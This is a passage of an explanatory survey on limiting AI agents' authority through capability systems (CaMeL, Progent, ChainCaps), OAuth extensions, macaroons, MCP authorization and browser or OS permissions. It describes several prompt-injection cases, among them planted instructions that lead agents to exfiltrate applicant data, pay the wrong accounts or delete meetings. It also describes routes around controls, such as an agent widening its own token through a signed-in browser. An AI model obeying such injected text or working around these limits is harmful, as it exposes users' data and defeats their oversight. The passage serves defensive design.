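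A more serious problem appears when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected only by CaMeL's fixed plans, with no data policies. They planted an instruction in a database of job applications to email the applicants' details to an outside address. A user then asked the first agent to send Julie a summary of some of the applications on Slack. That agent got the data from a database agent and put the summary into a request to a notification agent. The first two agents followed their plans. But the notification agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user, and wrote a plan with an extra step that emailed the details to the outside address.

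Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the new channels. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% matters more than its size suggests, because these rates are averages over a set of test attacks, and an attacker who knew about the weakness would target it every time. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the decline was small for the strongest models.

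CaMeL also limits an agent's usefulness. For instance, if the agent summarizing GitLab issue 745 found that it needed to read a second issue, it could do so only if the original plan had allowed for this.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks every tool call before it runs. Its rules, written in a small language designed for the purpose, allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments, the details the agent fills in. In one example, a user asks a banking agent to send money to Apple. The agent doesn't know the account number at first, so the early rules have to be loose. Once a trusted lookup tool returns the number, Progent allows transfers only to that account. A message planted in the transaction history can still persuade the agent to try another account, but Progent will block the transfer.

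The check involves no AI model. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that no rule covers. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent tries another way.

Writing rules for every task by hand would be tedious, so a language model drafts them from the user's request. It can revise them as the agent learns more, which is risky because some of that information may come from an attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says that a hostile tool result could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. A revised version of Progent guards against this by comparing the old and new rules. The new rules take effect automatically only if every tool call they allow was also allowed by the old ones. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, tests this condition. Rules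 that allow anything new need approval. Without it, the agent's authority can only shrink or stay the same as the task proceeds, which is a form of attenuation over time.

Shi and colleagues first reported that Progent, using both hand-written and model-written rules, cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%. The rate rose to 4.0% when attackers targeted the model that wrote the rules. In the revised paper, they reported a drop from 39.9% to 1.0%. In both versions, agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

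The 1.0% figure comes from runs in which the system simulated a careless user by approving every request to loosen the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each request, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so this review might not be too burdensome.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapted to the agent and its defence. On GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, five defences almost completely stopped a set of fixed attacks, but only Progent remained effective against the adaptive ones. A detector that had blocked every fixed attack let 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeed. This is good evidence for enforcing limits outside the model instead of trying to recognize malicious text.

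Ma and colleagues found that, across the defences they tested, attacks succeeded far more often when the user left the choice of action open, as in "do what the email asks". Such a request gives Progent little basis for a narrow rule and CaMeL little basis for a plan. People often use agents this way because they want the agent to work out the details.

Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the rules. A seller might plant text that persuades a shopping agent to choose the seller's product over a better one, and Progent would allow the purchase.

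### ChainCaps: safe calls that add up to a leak

An agent can also cause harm through a series of calls that are each acceptable. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent preparing a summary for executives. It reads a spreadsheet of salaries, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every step, but together the steps disclose confidential salaries, which the researchers call permission laundering.

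ChainCaps gives every piece of data a budget, which lists the places the data may still go. When a tool combines several pieces, the result may go only where all of them could have gone. If a tool t combines inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the budget of the output is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's own settings allow. Suppose the user may view the salaries on screen but not send them anywhere, while the web figures may go anywhere. A summary of both may then appear on the screen but may not leave by email. Rewording or reformatting it makes no difference, since no step can add a destination that one of the sources lacked. A person can authorize an exception with a signed token that works once, for one specific request.

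This also deals with the helper that gets salaries from one program and email access from another, because the restriction stays with the salaries. But ChainCaps can't tell which parts of a model's context influenced an output, so it applies the restriction to everything the model writes after restricted data enters the context. On a set of difficult but harmless tasks, this led to wrongful blocks in 45% of cases. Clearing the record between tasks cut that to 20%.

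Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 82 tasks, 56 of them attacks. Without ChainCaps, attacks succeeded between 25.2% and 67.8% of the time, depending on the model. With it, they succeeded between 0% and 4.8% of the time, and the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. Most of the remaining failures involved the command line, where an agent can, for example, write a script that later moves the data without ChainCaps detecting it.

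Those results depend on accurate descriptions of what each tool reads and where it can send data. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked 100% of attacks when experts wrote the descriptions, 90.9% when people wrote them using a checklist, and 27.3% when the descriptions were naive. With naive descriptions, agents also completed just half of the harmless tasks. An ordinary user who sets up an agent at home is more likely to write naive descriptions.

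### Actions without a fixed meaning

CaMeL, Progent and ChainCaps all depend on an action's effect being known before it happens. A call to "send_email" has a recipient and a body, and a rule can refer to both. A click has only a pair of coordinates, so adapting these designs to the screen takes additional mechanisms. Christodorescu and colleagues say that CaMeL assumes tools with clear meanings and that it makes no sense to write security policies for clicks and keystrokes. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't yet protect agents that use graphical interfaces, though they suggest that a policy might confine clicks to certain regions of the screen.

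Even where actions have clear meanings, a capability is only as narrow as the thing it refers to. Miller and colleagues point out that one of Linux's "POSIX capabilities", a set of permissions, lets a program change the owner of any file on the system. Similarly, a capability for a whole mailbox is too broad if the agent's task concerns one message.

The user may also not control this choice, because the service decides which permissions exist. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examines the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Listing a user's Google Analytics accounts takes a single operation, but the smallest permissions that allow it cover either 73 operations across three services or 148 across two. The first is read-only and the second allows editing, yet neither contains the other, so the principle of least privilege doesn't determine which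 to grant. The same problem arose in about 30% of the tasks Xu generated from Microsoft's main table and about 3% of those from Google's. Because the tasks were based on the structure of the tables rather than real use, these percentages don't measure how often users run into the problem.

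## How do access tokens limit an agent, and where do they stop?

The permissions in Google's and Microsoft's tables are OAuth permissions. OAuth, a standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a program use someone's account with an online service without learning the password. ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors use OAuth, so it already sets the limits for much of what agents do outside the browser.

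### From the consent screen to the service's check

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a free hour next week, but the assistant doesn't yet have access to the user's Google Calendar. The program running the assistant opens a Google page in the browser. The page's address includes a scope, which in OAuth is a short string that stands for a set of permitted operations. The scope for reading calendars ends in "calendar.readonly". The user signs in on Google's page, so the assistant never handles the password. Google then shows a consent screen that describes the scope in ordinary language, and the user agrees or refuses.

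If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to the assistant's program with a one-time code, which the program exchanges for an access token. To stop anyone who intercepts the code from doing the same, the program generates a random secret at the start and sends Google only a hash of it, from which nobody can work out the secret. It sends the secret itself when it collects the token.

The program then sends the token with every request to the calendar service, which checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the operation. A request to list next week's events succeeds, but a request to delete one fails, even if a prompt injection has caused the model to attempt the deletion. The main strength of tokens is that this check happens on Google's servers, where nothing the model reads can affect it.

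But the check is only as precise as the scope. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a proposal for authorizing agents task by task, points out that a scope covers a type of operation, not the particular operation a task requires. If a token allows sending email, a message to the user's manager and a message to an attacker both pass. Surapani and colleagues argue that systems should decide whether to allow each tool call instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start. Ibrahim and Li note in *Overlaying Governance* (2026) that a token's contents also stay fixed once the service has issued it, while an agent may come up with actions that no scope was designed to cover.

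### Adding an audience, an amount and a name

Several OAuth extensions make tokens more specific. One restricts a token's audience, the service that should accept it. An agent may have connections to a dozen services, some run by people the user doesn't know. If a service receives a token that also works elsewhere, its operator can use the token there. With the extension, the program names the service it wants to contact, and the authorization server issues a token for that service alone. Any other service should reject it.

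Another extension, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), makes the grant more precise. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell explain that a scope string is enough for "read my profile" but not for "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A", so their extension replaces or supplements the string with structured data. In their main example, a program asks permission to make one payment of 123.50 euros to a named merchant at a given account number. The bank shows the user these details on the consent screen and then enforces them. An injected instruction could still make the agent try to pay someone else, but the bank would refuse.

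If one entry in a request lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as data, it covers all four combinations. A program that only needs to read contacts and write photos therefore needs two separate entries, which can go in the same request. Each service also defines its own fields, so Lodderstedt and colleagues could not offer a standard way to tell whether one request covers more access than another. That makes it harder to build a general tool that checks whether an agent is passing on less access than it has.

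An agent often can't determine the amount of a payment until checkout. The IETF's August 2026 draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* would let a bank refuse a payment and return details of the exact authorization that is missing, such as permission to pay 100 euros to a particular account. The agent could then ask the user for that authorization.

Token exchange, or RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, cover both impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the service can't tell that an agent is involved. With delegation, it also identifies the agent, in a field called "act", short for actor. The readable part of such a token might look like this:

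```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" },
  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com",
  "scope": "calendar.read"
}
```

Here Alice is the principal, the travel agent is acting for her, and the token works only at the calendar service and only for reading. If the travel agent passes the job to a subagent, the subagent's name goes into "act" and the travel agent's name moves one level further in. These nested names can become unreliable. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, observe that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking the chain over several exchanges. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, also finds no consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token.

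An ordinary access token also works for anyone who holds it. RFC 9449 describes sender-bound tokens, which work only with a key held by the program that requested them. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one, and has the authorization server tie the token to the public one. With every request, it sends a freshly signed proof that covers the request's address and type. Someone who copies the token from a log file can't produce this proof, so they can't use the token. Sender-bound tokens don't protect against a hijacked agent, because the agent's own program holds the key and will sign the agent's requests as usual.

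Even with all these extensions, a permitted action can have results that nobody considered when approving the grant. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) covers calls that return something new, such as a shared folder. The token allowed the agent to create the folder, but the user may never have decided what the agent could do with it afterwards.

### Macaroons

With token exchange, a program that wants a weaker token has to ask the authorization server for one. With macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, the holder can make a weaker token on its own. A macaroon is a token with a list of restrictions, called caveats, and any holder can add caveats but not remove them.

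This works through a chain of signatures. The service has a secret key K. It creates a macaroon with an identifier and computes a signature from the two, using HMAC, a function that mixes a key with a message and can't be run backwards. Each new caveat c is then signed using the previous signature as the key:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂)

Suppose a file service gives a user's program a macaroon for a whole drive, with signature s₀. To let a subagent read some invoices, the program adds c₁, "only the invoices folder", and c₂, "only reading". It gives the subagent the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. To drop the second caveat, the subagent would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. It can add a third caveat, such as a time limit, and pass the result on. For each request, the service uses K to recompute the chain, then checks that the final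 signature matches the one sent and that the request meets every caveat.

Macaroons therefore provide attenuation, as capabilities do, and each step down the chain can only narrow the authority already granted. Unlike the object capabilities in the previous section, macaroons are strings of bits, so an agent could copy one into an email or a web form. Whoever received it could use it, unless a caveat ties it to a particular user or key. Boebert's objection to capabilities holds in this situation. The service must also be able to check each caveat. It can check "only invoices from before 2020" if it records dates, but it can't check "only what the user would want".

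The protection also depends on which part of the system holds each macaroon. Giving a model a restricted copy does not limit it if it can also get the original macaroon, which grants access to the whole drive.

### Proving that a user delegated the task

An "act" field shows a service that an agent is involved but not much about the agent or its job. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller record of three tokens. The user's ID token is the kind that "Sign in with Google" already uses. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe what it is able to do and where it tends to fail. The user signs the new part, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

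A service that receives the delegation token can check the signature, look up both identities with the provider that issued them, and decide whether to allow the request. It can also respond to the agent's limitations, for example by sending a case to a human when the agent can't handle part of the material. The record may also help later if somebody disputes what the user approved.

South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks ("draft a financial report") and limiting its resources ("this folder, read-only"). They recommend resource limits as the foundation because an ordinary program can enforce them, whereas a task's boundaries are often open to interpretation. Users could still write their wishes in plain language, and a language model would turn these into formal rules for the user to review before they take effect. In one example, a user lets an agent read and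 write the "projectAlpha" folders but not the financial ones.

That review is important because a model that overlooks a folder called "Q3 forecasts" would produce valid rules that fail to cover it. South and colleagues left testing this translation to later work. Their scheme also requires services to accept the new tokens, and a service that ignores the delegation token gets no benefit from it.

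### MCP: asking for more as the task goes on

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools and data, has gone further in practice. Its current rules, set out in *Authorization* (2026), are part of a revision dated July 28. If a program contacts a protected MCP server without a token, the server refuses and should list the scopes it requires, such as "files:read". The program should request only those scopes and must name the server as the token's audience. The server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass a token on to another service. Dissanayaka's *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (2026) traces these requirements to earlier failures, including confused deputies.

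If the agent later tries to change a file, the server can reply that this requires the "files:write" scope. The program then requests a new token that covers its old scopes plus the new one. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time and need more privileges along the way. This procedure lets a grant start small, which is better than asking for everything on the first day. But it only adds scopes, so a program that needed to write to one file in the morning may still have write access in the afternoon, unless its developer has arranged for it to give that up.

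Authorization is also optional under these rules. When a server doesn't list the scopes for a request, the program asks for every scope in the basic set the server advertises. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates directly with the agent's program should not follow the rules at all. Instead, it takes its credentials from the "environment", meaning the keys and passwords already available to programs in that account, which is another case of ambient authority.

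The IETF hasn't finished a standard for agents. Charter text circulated on its OAuth group's mailing list includes the authorization of automated agents among the group's current topics, but in June 2026 the group was still sorting through overlapping proposals. IETF minutes include the question "Is it way too early?" *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, is probably the furthest along. An IETF group on software identity has adopted it and continued it under a new name. The draft mostly explains how to apply existing standards to agents. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) takes a similar approach, combining user consent with audience restriction, sender-bound tokens and token exchange. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) instead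 proposes a separate protocol.

The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) describes a way for users to authorize agents explicitly, but it expired in February 2026. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and many never become standards.

### Signed payment mandates

Payment systems can also grant an agent narrow authority. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a "mandate" with a cryptographic key. In the original design, an intent mandate records what the user wants, such as a pair of running shoes for at most $120 by Friday. Once the agent has found a pair, a cart mandate specifies the exact item, price and merchant. If the user is present, they sign the cart mandate too. If the user is away, the agent can buy only within the limits of the intent mandate.

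A rich authorization request can carry much the same details as a mandate, but the two differ mostly in who vouches for those details. With OAuth, the bank's server issues a token after the user consents, while a mandate carries the user's own signature, which the merchant and the payment provider can each check themselves.

A mandate is much safer than giving the agent a card number and telling it to stay within a budget. South and colleagues warn against doing that because the limit depends on the model following its instructions. They recommend having the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit. But the signature on a mandate shows only that the user's key approved the purchase, not that the user read the details. And if an agent fills in an ordinary checkout form with a saved card, it may never present a mandate.

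### One scope for every repository

Good standards don't help much if the services that use them offer only broad scopes. Parkinson and colleagues give GitHub as an example. A user can create a "classic" personal access token and paste it into an agent's settings. If the token has the "repo" scope, an agent working through GitHub's MCP server can access all of the user's repositories. The agent then has about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, but summarizing one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools.

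GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which a user can limit to reading a single repository. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve a different repository. A user who doesn't want to create a new token several times a day has a good reason to pick the broad token.

People grant too many privileges even when the work is predictable. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs attached to repositories. It found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed, even though their steps, unlike an agent's, are written in advance.

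### Two smallest grants

Even a user who is willing to create the narrowest possible token may find that none is narrow enough for the task, as with the Google Analytics permissions in the previous section. Xu found this problem in 3.2% of tasks for Google and in 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, depending on the type of access.

A grant is sufficient for a task if it allows every operation the task needs. One grant is smaller than another if the second allows everything the first does and more. A grant is minimal if no sufficient grant is smaller, and a task may have more than one minimal grant.

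Microsoft's table lists two minimal grants for managing application registrations, the entries that let apps work with an organization's Microsoft accounts. One grant is a single permission, and the other is a pair of permissions that together are enough for the task.

| | Application.ReadWrite.All | AppRegistration.Create and Directory.Read.All |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 243 | 297 |
| Operations that change something | 153 | 20 |
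| Operations that don't | 90 | 277 |

The pair of permissions allows more operations than the single permission, but nearly all of them only read, while almost two thirds of the single permission's operations change something. An administrator who worries that a hijacked agent might alter the organization's accounts should choose the pair. One who worries more about the agent reading and leaking information about staff may prefer the single permission.

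Microsoft rates most permissions from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't help compare grants. Among the pairs of grants that Xu could not rank, both grants had the same rating in 67.4% of pairs for one of the two main types of access and 74.4% for the other. In one case, two grants were both rated 4, although one allowed 355 operations and the other allowed 11.

Letting a model choose the grant is also risky. Xu gave six models a mixture of minimal and larger grants and asked for the one with the least extra authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of the decisions, another grant on the list gave no more authority on any of Xu's four measures (operations allowed, changes allowed, services reached and administrative access) and less on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. The service could also add a permission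 that covers only what the competing grants have in common, though it might not want to maintain one for every task.

### MiniScope: calculating the grant

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built *MiniScope*, a system that works out which scopes to ask for. They collected the documentation of ten services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, and listed which operations each scope allows. If one scope allows everything another does and more, MiniScope places it higher in a hierarchy. Scope names are a poor guide to which scopes include others. In Outlook, for instance, "Mail.ReadWrite" doesn't include everything in "Mail.Read", though its name suggests it does.

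When a user makes a request, the agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all:

minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if the set includes scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is based on the number of operations the scope allows. The condition is that each call in the plan must have at least one chosen scope that permits it.

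Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than the job needs. Suppose each scope has a score for how much access it gives. P scores 2 and permits the first call, Q scores 4 and permits the second, and R scores 5 and permits both. Choosing call by call gives P and Q, which total 6, although R alone would be enough at 5. Such overlaps are possible in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 operations are each permitted by more than one branch of the hierarchy. They may seldom matter much in practice, since in Xu's tests on Google's tables, picking the narrowest grant one step at a time produced the smallest grant for the whole job in at least 98.8% of cases.

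MiniScope then asks the user to refuse the scopes or allow them once, for this session or always. It holds the real credentials and gives the agent a substitute token, so every call must pass MiniScope's check. In one example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event. The agent gets read-only access, opens the email and finds an injected instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then asks the user for permission to send and delete messages, which gives a user who only wanted a reply a chance to notice that something is wrong.

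For comparison, Zhu and colleagues asked five language models to choose the scopes for the same plans. The commercial models found the best set 70% to 83% of the time and the open-source ones 20% to 34%. MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the time a task took. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it needed the user's confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Language models wrote all the requests, so real users might see different rates.

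Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with what their advertised features needed, and found six connectors that requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. Its advertised features were read-only, but the scopes also let it change and delete email. An optional scope in Claude's Google Drive connector likewise let it modify and delete files. These findings date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

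MiniScope doesn't restrict how an agent uses a scope once the user has granted it. If the user has allowed the agent to send email, MiniScope won't block a message to an attacker. MiniScope also uses a cost formula to choose between permissions, and the user never sees that choice. For the application registrations, counting operations would favour the single permission, which allows 243, over the pair, and so would select the grant that allows 153 kinds of change. A formula that gave changes more weight could select the pair. Zhu and colleagues let developers alter the formula but don't settle how to set it.

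### A signed-in browser has no scopes

All of this applies only to requests that carry a token. When a computer-use agent clicks something in a signed-in browser, the browser attaches the session cookie instead of a token, and the website responds as it would to the user. No consent screen has described the task, the site has no scope to check, and no "act" field shows that an agent is involved.

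The user in the earlier example wanted to find a free hour. If the assistant uses the calendar connector, an injected instruction to delete Thursday's meetings fails because the token only allows reading. If the assistant works in the browser, it can open Thursday and click "Delete", and the site allows this because users can delete their own meetings.

South and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that signs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's ordinary login and gets the physician's access to every patient record. The agent can't process video, so it bases a diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard note that it did not use all the available information. The physician overlooks the note. If the login had identified the user as a text-only agent, the portal could have requested a human review of the recording.

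Narrowing a token also doesn't restrict an open browser session with the same service. An agent that tries a connector before the browser, as Claude does in Cowork, could fail at the connector because the token lacks the required scope, then do the same thing through the website. It may even be able to get itself a broader token by clicking "Allow" on a consent screen in the signed-in browser, unless the service asks for a password or other confirmation the agent can't supply. The new token could keep working after the user closes the browser.

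Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how best to set scopes for computer-use agents. They think their method would carry over if someone could define a suitable hierarchy of permissions. They could build such a hierarchy for Gmail from Google's published list of operations and scopes, but nobody publishes a similar list for the buttons on a web page.

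## What can be limited when the agent works through the screen?

The operating system and the browser have no information about what the buttons on a web page do, so they handle a click that opens Thursday's meeting in the same way as one that deletes it. When an agent clicks, the operating system finds the window at that point and passes it the click and its position. If the window belongs to a browser, the browser finds the page element there and runs the code that the site has attached to it, and that code alone determines what the click does.

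Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, point out that the same click could log the user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. What is under the pointer can change between the screenshot and the click, for instance if a banner loads and pushes the page down.

A rule that blocks clicks on any button labelled "Delete" can miss deletions, because a site's developers choose its labels and may use "Remove", "Decline" or a picture of a bin. A hostile page could label its delete button "Next", and a keyboard shortcut involves no button at all. Christodorescu and colleagues describe this as a case of the "semantic gap", an old problem in computer security. Rules about clicks and keystrokes break easily, while a rule such as "don't delete meetings" may give the system nothing definite to check.

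The available controls therefore either limit where the agent can click or replace the click with something whose meaning is known.

### Which apps may the agent control?

A separate operating-system account or a virtual machine limits what the agent can reach, but not what it does on sites the user signs in to from that account or machine. Users can easily undo the benefit by signing in to all their usual sites for convenience.

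App-by-app approval is more precise, and Apple is adding more of it in macOS 27.3. Apple announced on November 16 that it would split the "Device Control and Data Access" switch in two, according to MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, links the change to agents. One of the new settings, Accessibility, is for assistive technologies, and Hackett reports that apps will have to go through an entitlement process to get it. The other, "System & App Protection Override", is for apps that automate tasks or control other apps. It lets the user choose which apps an agent may control, such as Mail but not Messages.

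Per-app permissions can keep an agent out of whole apps, but an agent with permission to control the Calendar app can still delete every meeting in it. Permission to control a browser is broader, since it can include every site where the user is logged in. Permission to control an app that runs typed commands, such as Terminal, can let the agent do most of what the user's account can do.

The settings are also easy to get wrong. Tsai tried the second beta and found them confusing (*System & App Protection Override*, 2026). To limit an agent to certain apps, the user must click a plus button, select the agent's app and then click "Choose Apps". The alternative, "Override System Protections", lets the agent control the entire Mac. According to Apple's support page, which Tsai quotes, that includes browsing websites as the user and monitoring everything the user does. The dialog is huge and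 has many red buttons, so few people will agree to it by accident, but they may well agree because their agent doesn't work properly without the override.

The Accessibility pane still describes apps as able to "control apps as if they were you", so a user who limits an agent in one pane may leave it unrestricted in the other. Apple has also added an option to make an app request access each time it needs it, and an indicator for when one app is using the override to control another.

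Permission to control apps can also undermine limits on files. Pandey describes a beta feature that makes apps request sensitive folders individually, but Tsai notes that an app can get at some protected data by controlling other apps. If an agent has no access to a folder but is allowed to control a program that does, it may be able to open the files there and read them off the screen.

Google's Gemini app for Mac has its own controls for which apps Gemini may use. Cross reports that "Always allow" applies to later tasks as well as the current one. A user who chooses it for Mail in one task and for a code editor in another may therefore have given later tasks access to both. A prompt injection in an email could then cause Gemini to act in the editor. Google warns in its documentation that code editors and developer tools carry a higher risk, because an agent there might run commands or change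 files unexpectedly.

On Windows 11, the Agent Workspace and its consent requirement for personal folders can keep an agent away from the user's documents, but they don't distinguish one click from another inside a program the agent is allowed to use.

### Which sites may it visit?

A browser can set limits by site, which an operating system generally can't. The simplest limit is a signed-out mode, in which the agent opens pages without the user's cookies. The agent can still compare flight prices, but if it follows an injected instruction to delete the user's meetings, it reaches only a sign-in page. It may still leak whatever the user typed into the request. It also can't do most of what people want an agent in their own browser to do, and once the user signs in to a site, the agent has the full session there.

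A site allow-list lets the agent work in some accounts but not others, such as the user's calendar but not their bank. However, an entry that covers a company's whole domain might let the agent into the user's mail and file storage there as well as the calendar.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a more elaborate design from Google. Chrome's security already depends on keeping websites apart, so that a page from one site can't read a page from another. An agent that works across sites can break that separation, because it can read something on one and type it into another. Google's design gives each task two sets of origins, which are roughly the addresses of individual sites. The agent may read pages from origins in either set, but may click and type only on those in the read-writable set.

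Suppose a user asks the agent to collect the ingredients from a recipe and order them from a grocer. The recipe site would go in the first set and the grocer in the second. If the recipe page contains an advertisement from a third site, the browser doesn't pass it to the model. An injected comment under the recipe could still reach the model, but if it contains an instruction to open the user's webmail, a "gating function" must decide whether the mail site is relevant to the task. That function doesn't receive the web page, so the comment can't influence it directly.

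An attacker might trick the agent into opening a web address that contains private information, and visiting that address would leak the information. To prevent this, Chrome also limits addresses generated by the model to known, public ones.

None of this controls what the agent does within a site where it may click. To address that, Google added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the raw page. If the user only wanted to find a free hour, the critic could veto a click that deletes a meeting. This check relies on the model's judgement and on an accurate description of the click. Parker gives no figures for how often it catches a bad action.

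Parker also says Chrome's first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it did not yet fully separate reading from acting. Google planned to adjust the system as it learned which tasks the limits hindered.

Site limits can also fail because of other software in the browser. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude's Chrome extension. Anyone who limits which sites an agent can use should therefore also check which extensions are installed.

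Companies can use Chrome's business version to stop an agent from exceeding the authority of the employee it works for. Google Cloud says that if an employee isn't authorized to see or export certain data, the employee's agent isn't either. This doesn't limit the agent to what a task needs, so an agent working for someone in payroll could still open the whole payroll.

### Permissions for a browser session

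In November 2026, engineers at Google proposed building agent permissions into a protocol that programs use to control browsers. The protocol, W3C's *WebDriver BiDi* (2026), is a working draft from the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes many of the web's standards. Its designers originally meant it for automated testing, in which a developer's own program clicks through a site to check that it works. Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) explains that the protocol assumes complete trust between the program and the browser, so it gives the program almost unlimited control. That much control is reasonable for a test but not for an agent in someone's signed-in browser.

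The proposal adds a "restricted session", which starts with only default permissions, and the agent has to request any others. An access control list sets which sites the agent may visit, which commands it may send to the browser and which events the browser will report to it. These permissions can apply to the whole session or only to certain tabs. The browser can mark the tabs that an AI is operating, and the user can withdraw permissions or stop the agent.

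The list treats the agent's session as a subject separate from the user's account, so the agent can have less authority than its user. In an example reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁”*, a user lets an agent look for products on a shopping site but not open an outside payment site.

The engineers acknowledge that if the agent may click on a page, the system can't distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes information. A user could protect the meetings in a calendar by letting the agent read it but not click. But the agent may need to click to reach next week, and that permission would also let it click "Delete".

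The list also has little effect on an agent that moves the mouse through the operating system, because the list restricts only programs that control the browser through this protocol. A user would have to restrict such an agent in the operating system as well.

The proposal is at an early stage, and Google has not decided whether to include it in Chrome. The engineers hope other browsers will adopt the same system.

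### Checking the request instead of the click

Clicks on a web page may look alike to the browser even though they usually have different effects. In a web calendar, deleting a meeting sends the server a different request from showing next week. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that applies its rules to these requests. It can block a deletion whether the agent clicks a button or presses a key, because either way the page must send the server a request to delete the meeting.

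This is a promising way to limit browser agents because it doesn't depend on what the page looks like. In the earlier example of GitLab issue 745, a rule could allow requests that add a comment to that issue and refuse requests that change anything else. But writing such a rule requires knowing what each request means, and ceLLMate relies on websites' developers for some of that information. Working out the right rules from a user's plain-language task is also an open research problem.

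Foerster and colleagues add that the method is hard to extend to agents that operate a whole desktop. Many actions in desktop programs, such as deleting a paragraph or changing a setting, send no web request that a system could check.

### When the site names its actions

A website could remove some of this guesswork by listing the actions an agent can take. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* describes a proposed standard through which a page declares named tools, such as "checkout" or "filter_results", and the inputs each one needs. Developers can write the tools in JavaScript, the web's main programming language, or add labels to existing forms. The tools run visibly on the page, so the user can watch the result.

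In the to-do list example in *AI agents and the web* (Brosset, 2025), an agent without WebMCP has to study the page's code or a screenshot to work out which box creates a task and which button deletes one. WebMCP lets the browser give the agent a list of the page's actions, which might include "create_task", "complete_task" and "delete_task".

A rule can refer to tools by name. A user could let the agent create and complete tasks but not delete them, and a system like Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, could enforce that without interpreting a screenshot. A rule might also check a call's arguments, for example by allowing "complete_task" only for tasks in one list.

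But Brosset notes that WebMCP doesn't prevent agents from using a page in other ways. If a rule blocks the "delete_task" tool and the agent can still click, it can click the "Delete" button instead. For the rule to work as a limit, the browser or the agent's own software has to block ordinary clicks on that page as well. That might make the agent much less useful on sites that declare only some of their functions as tools.

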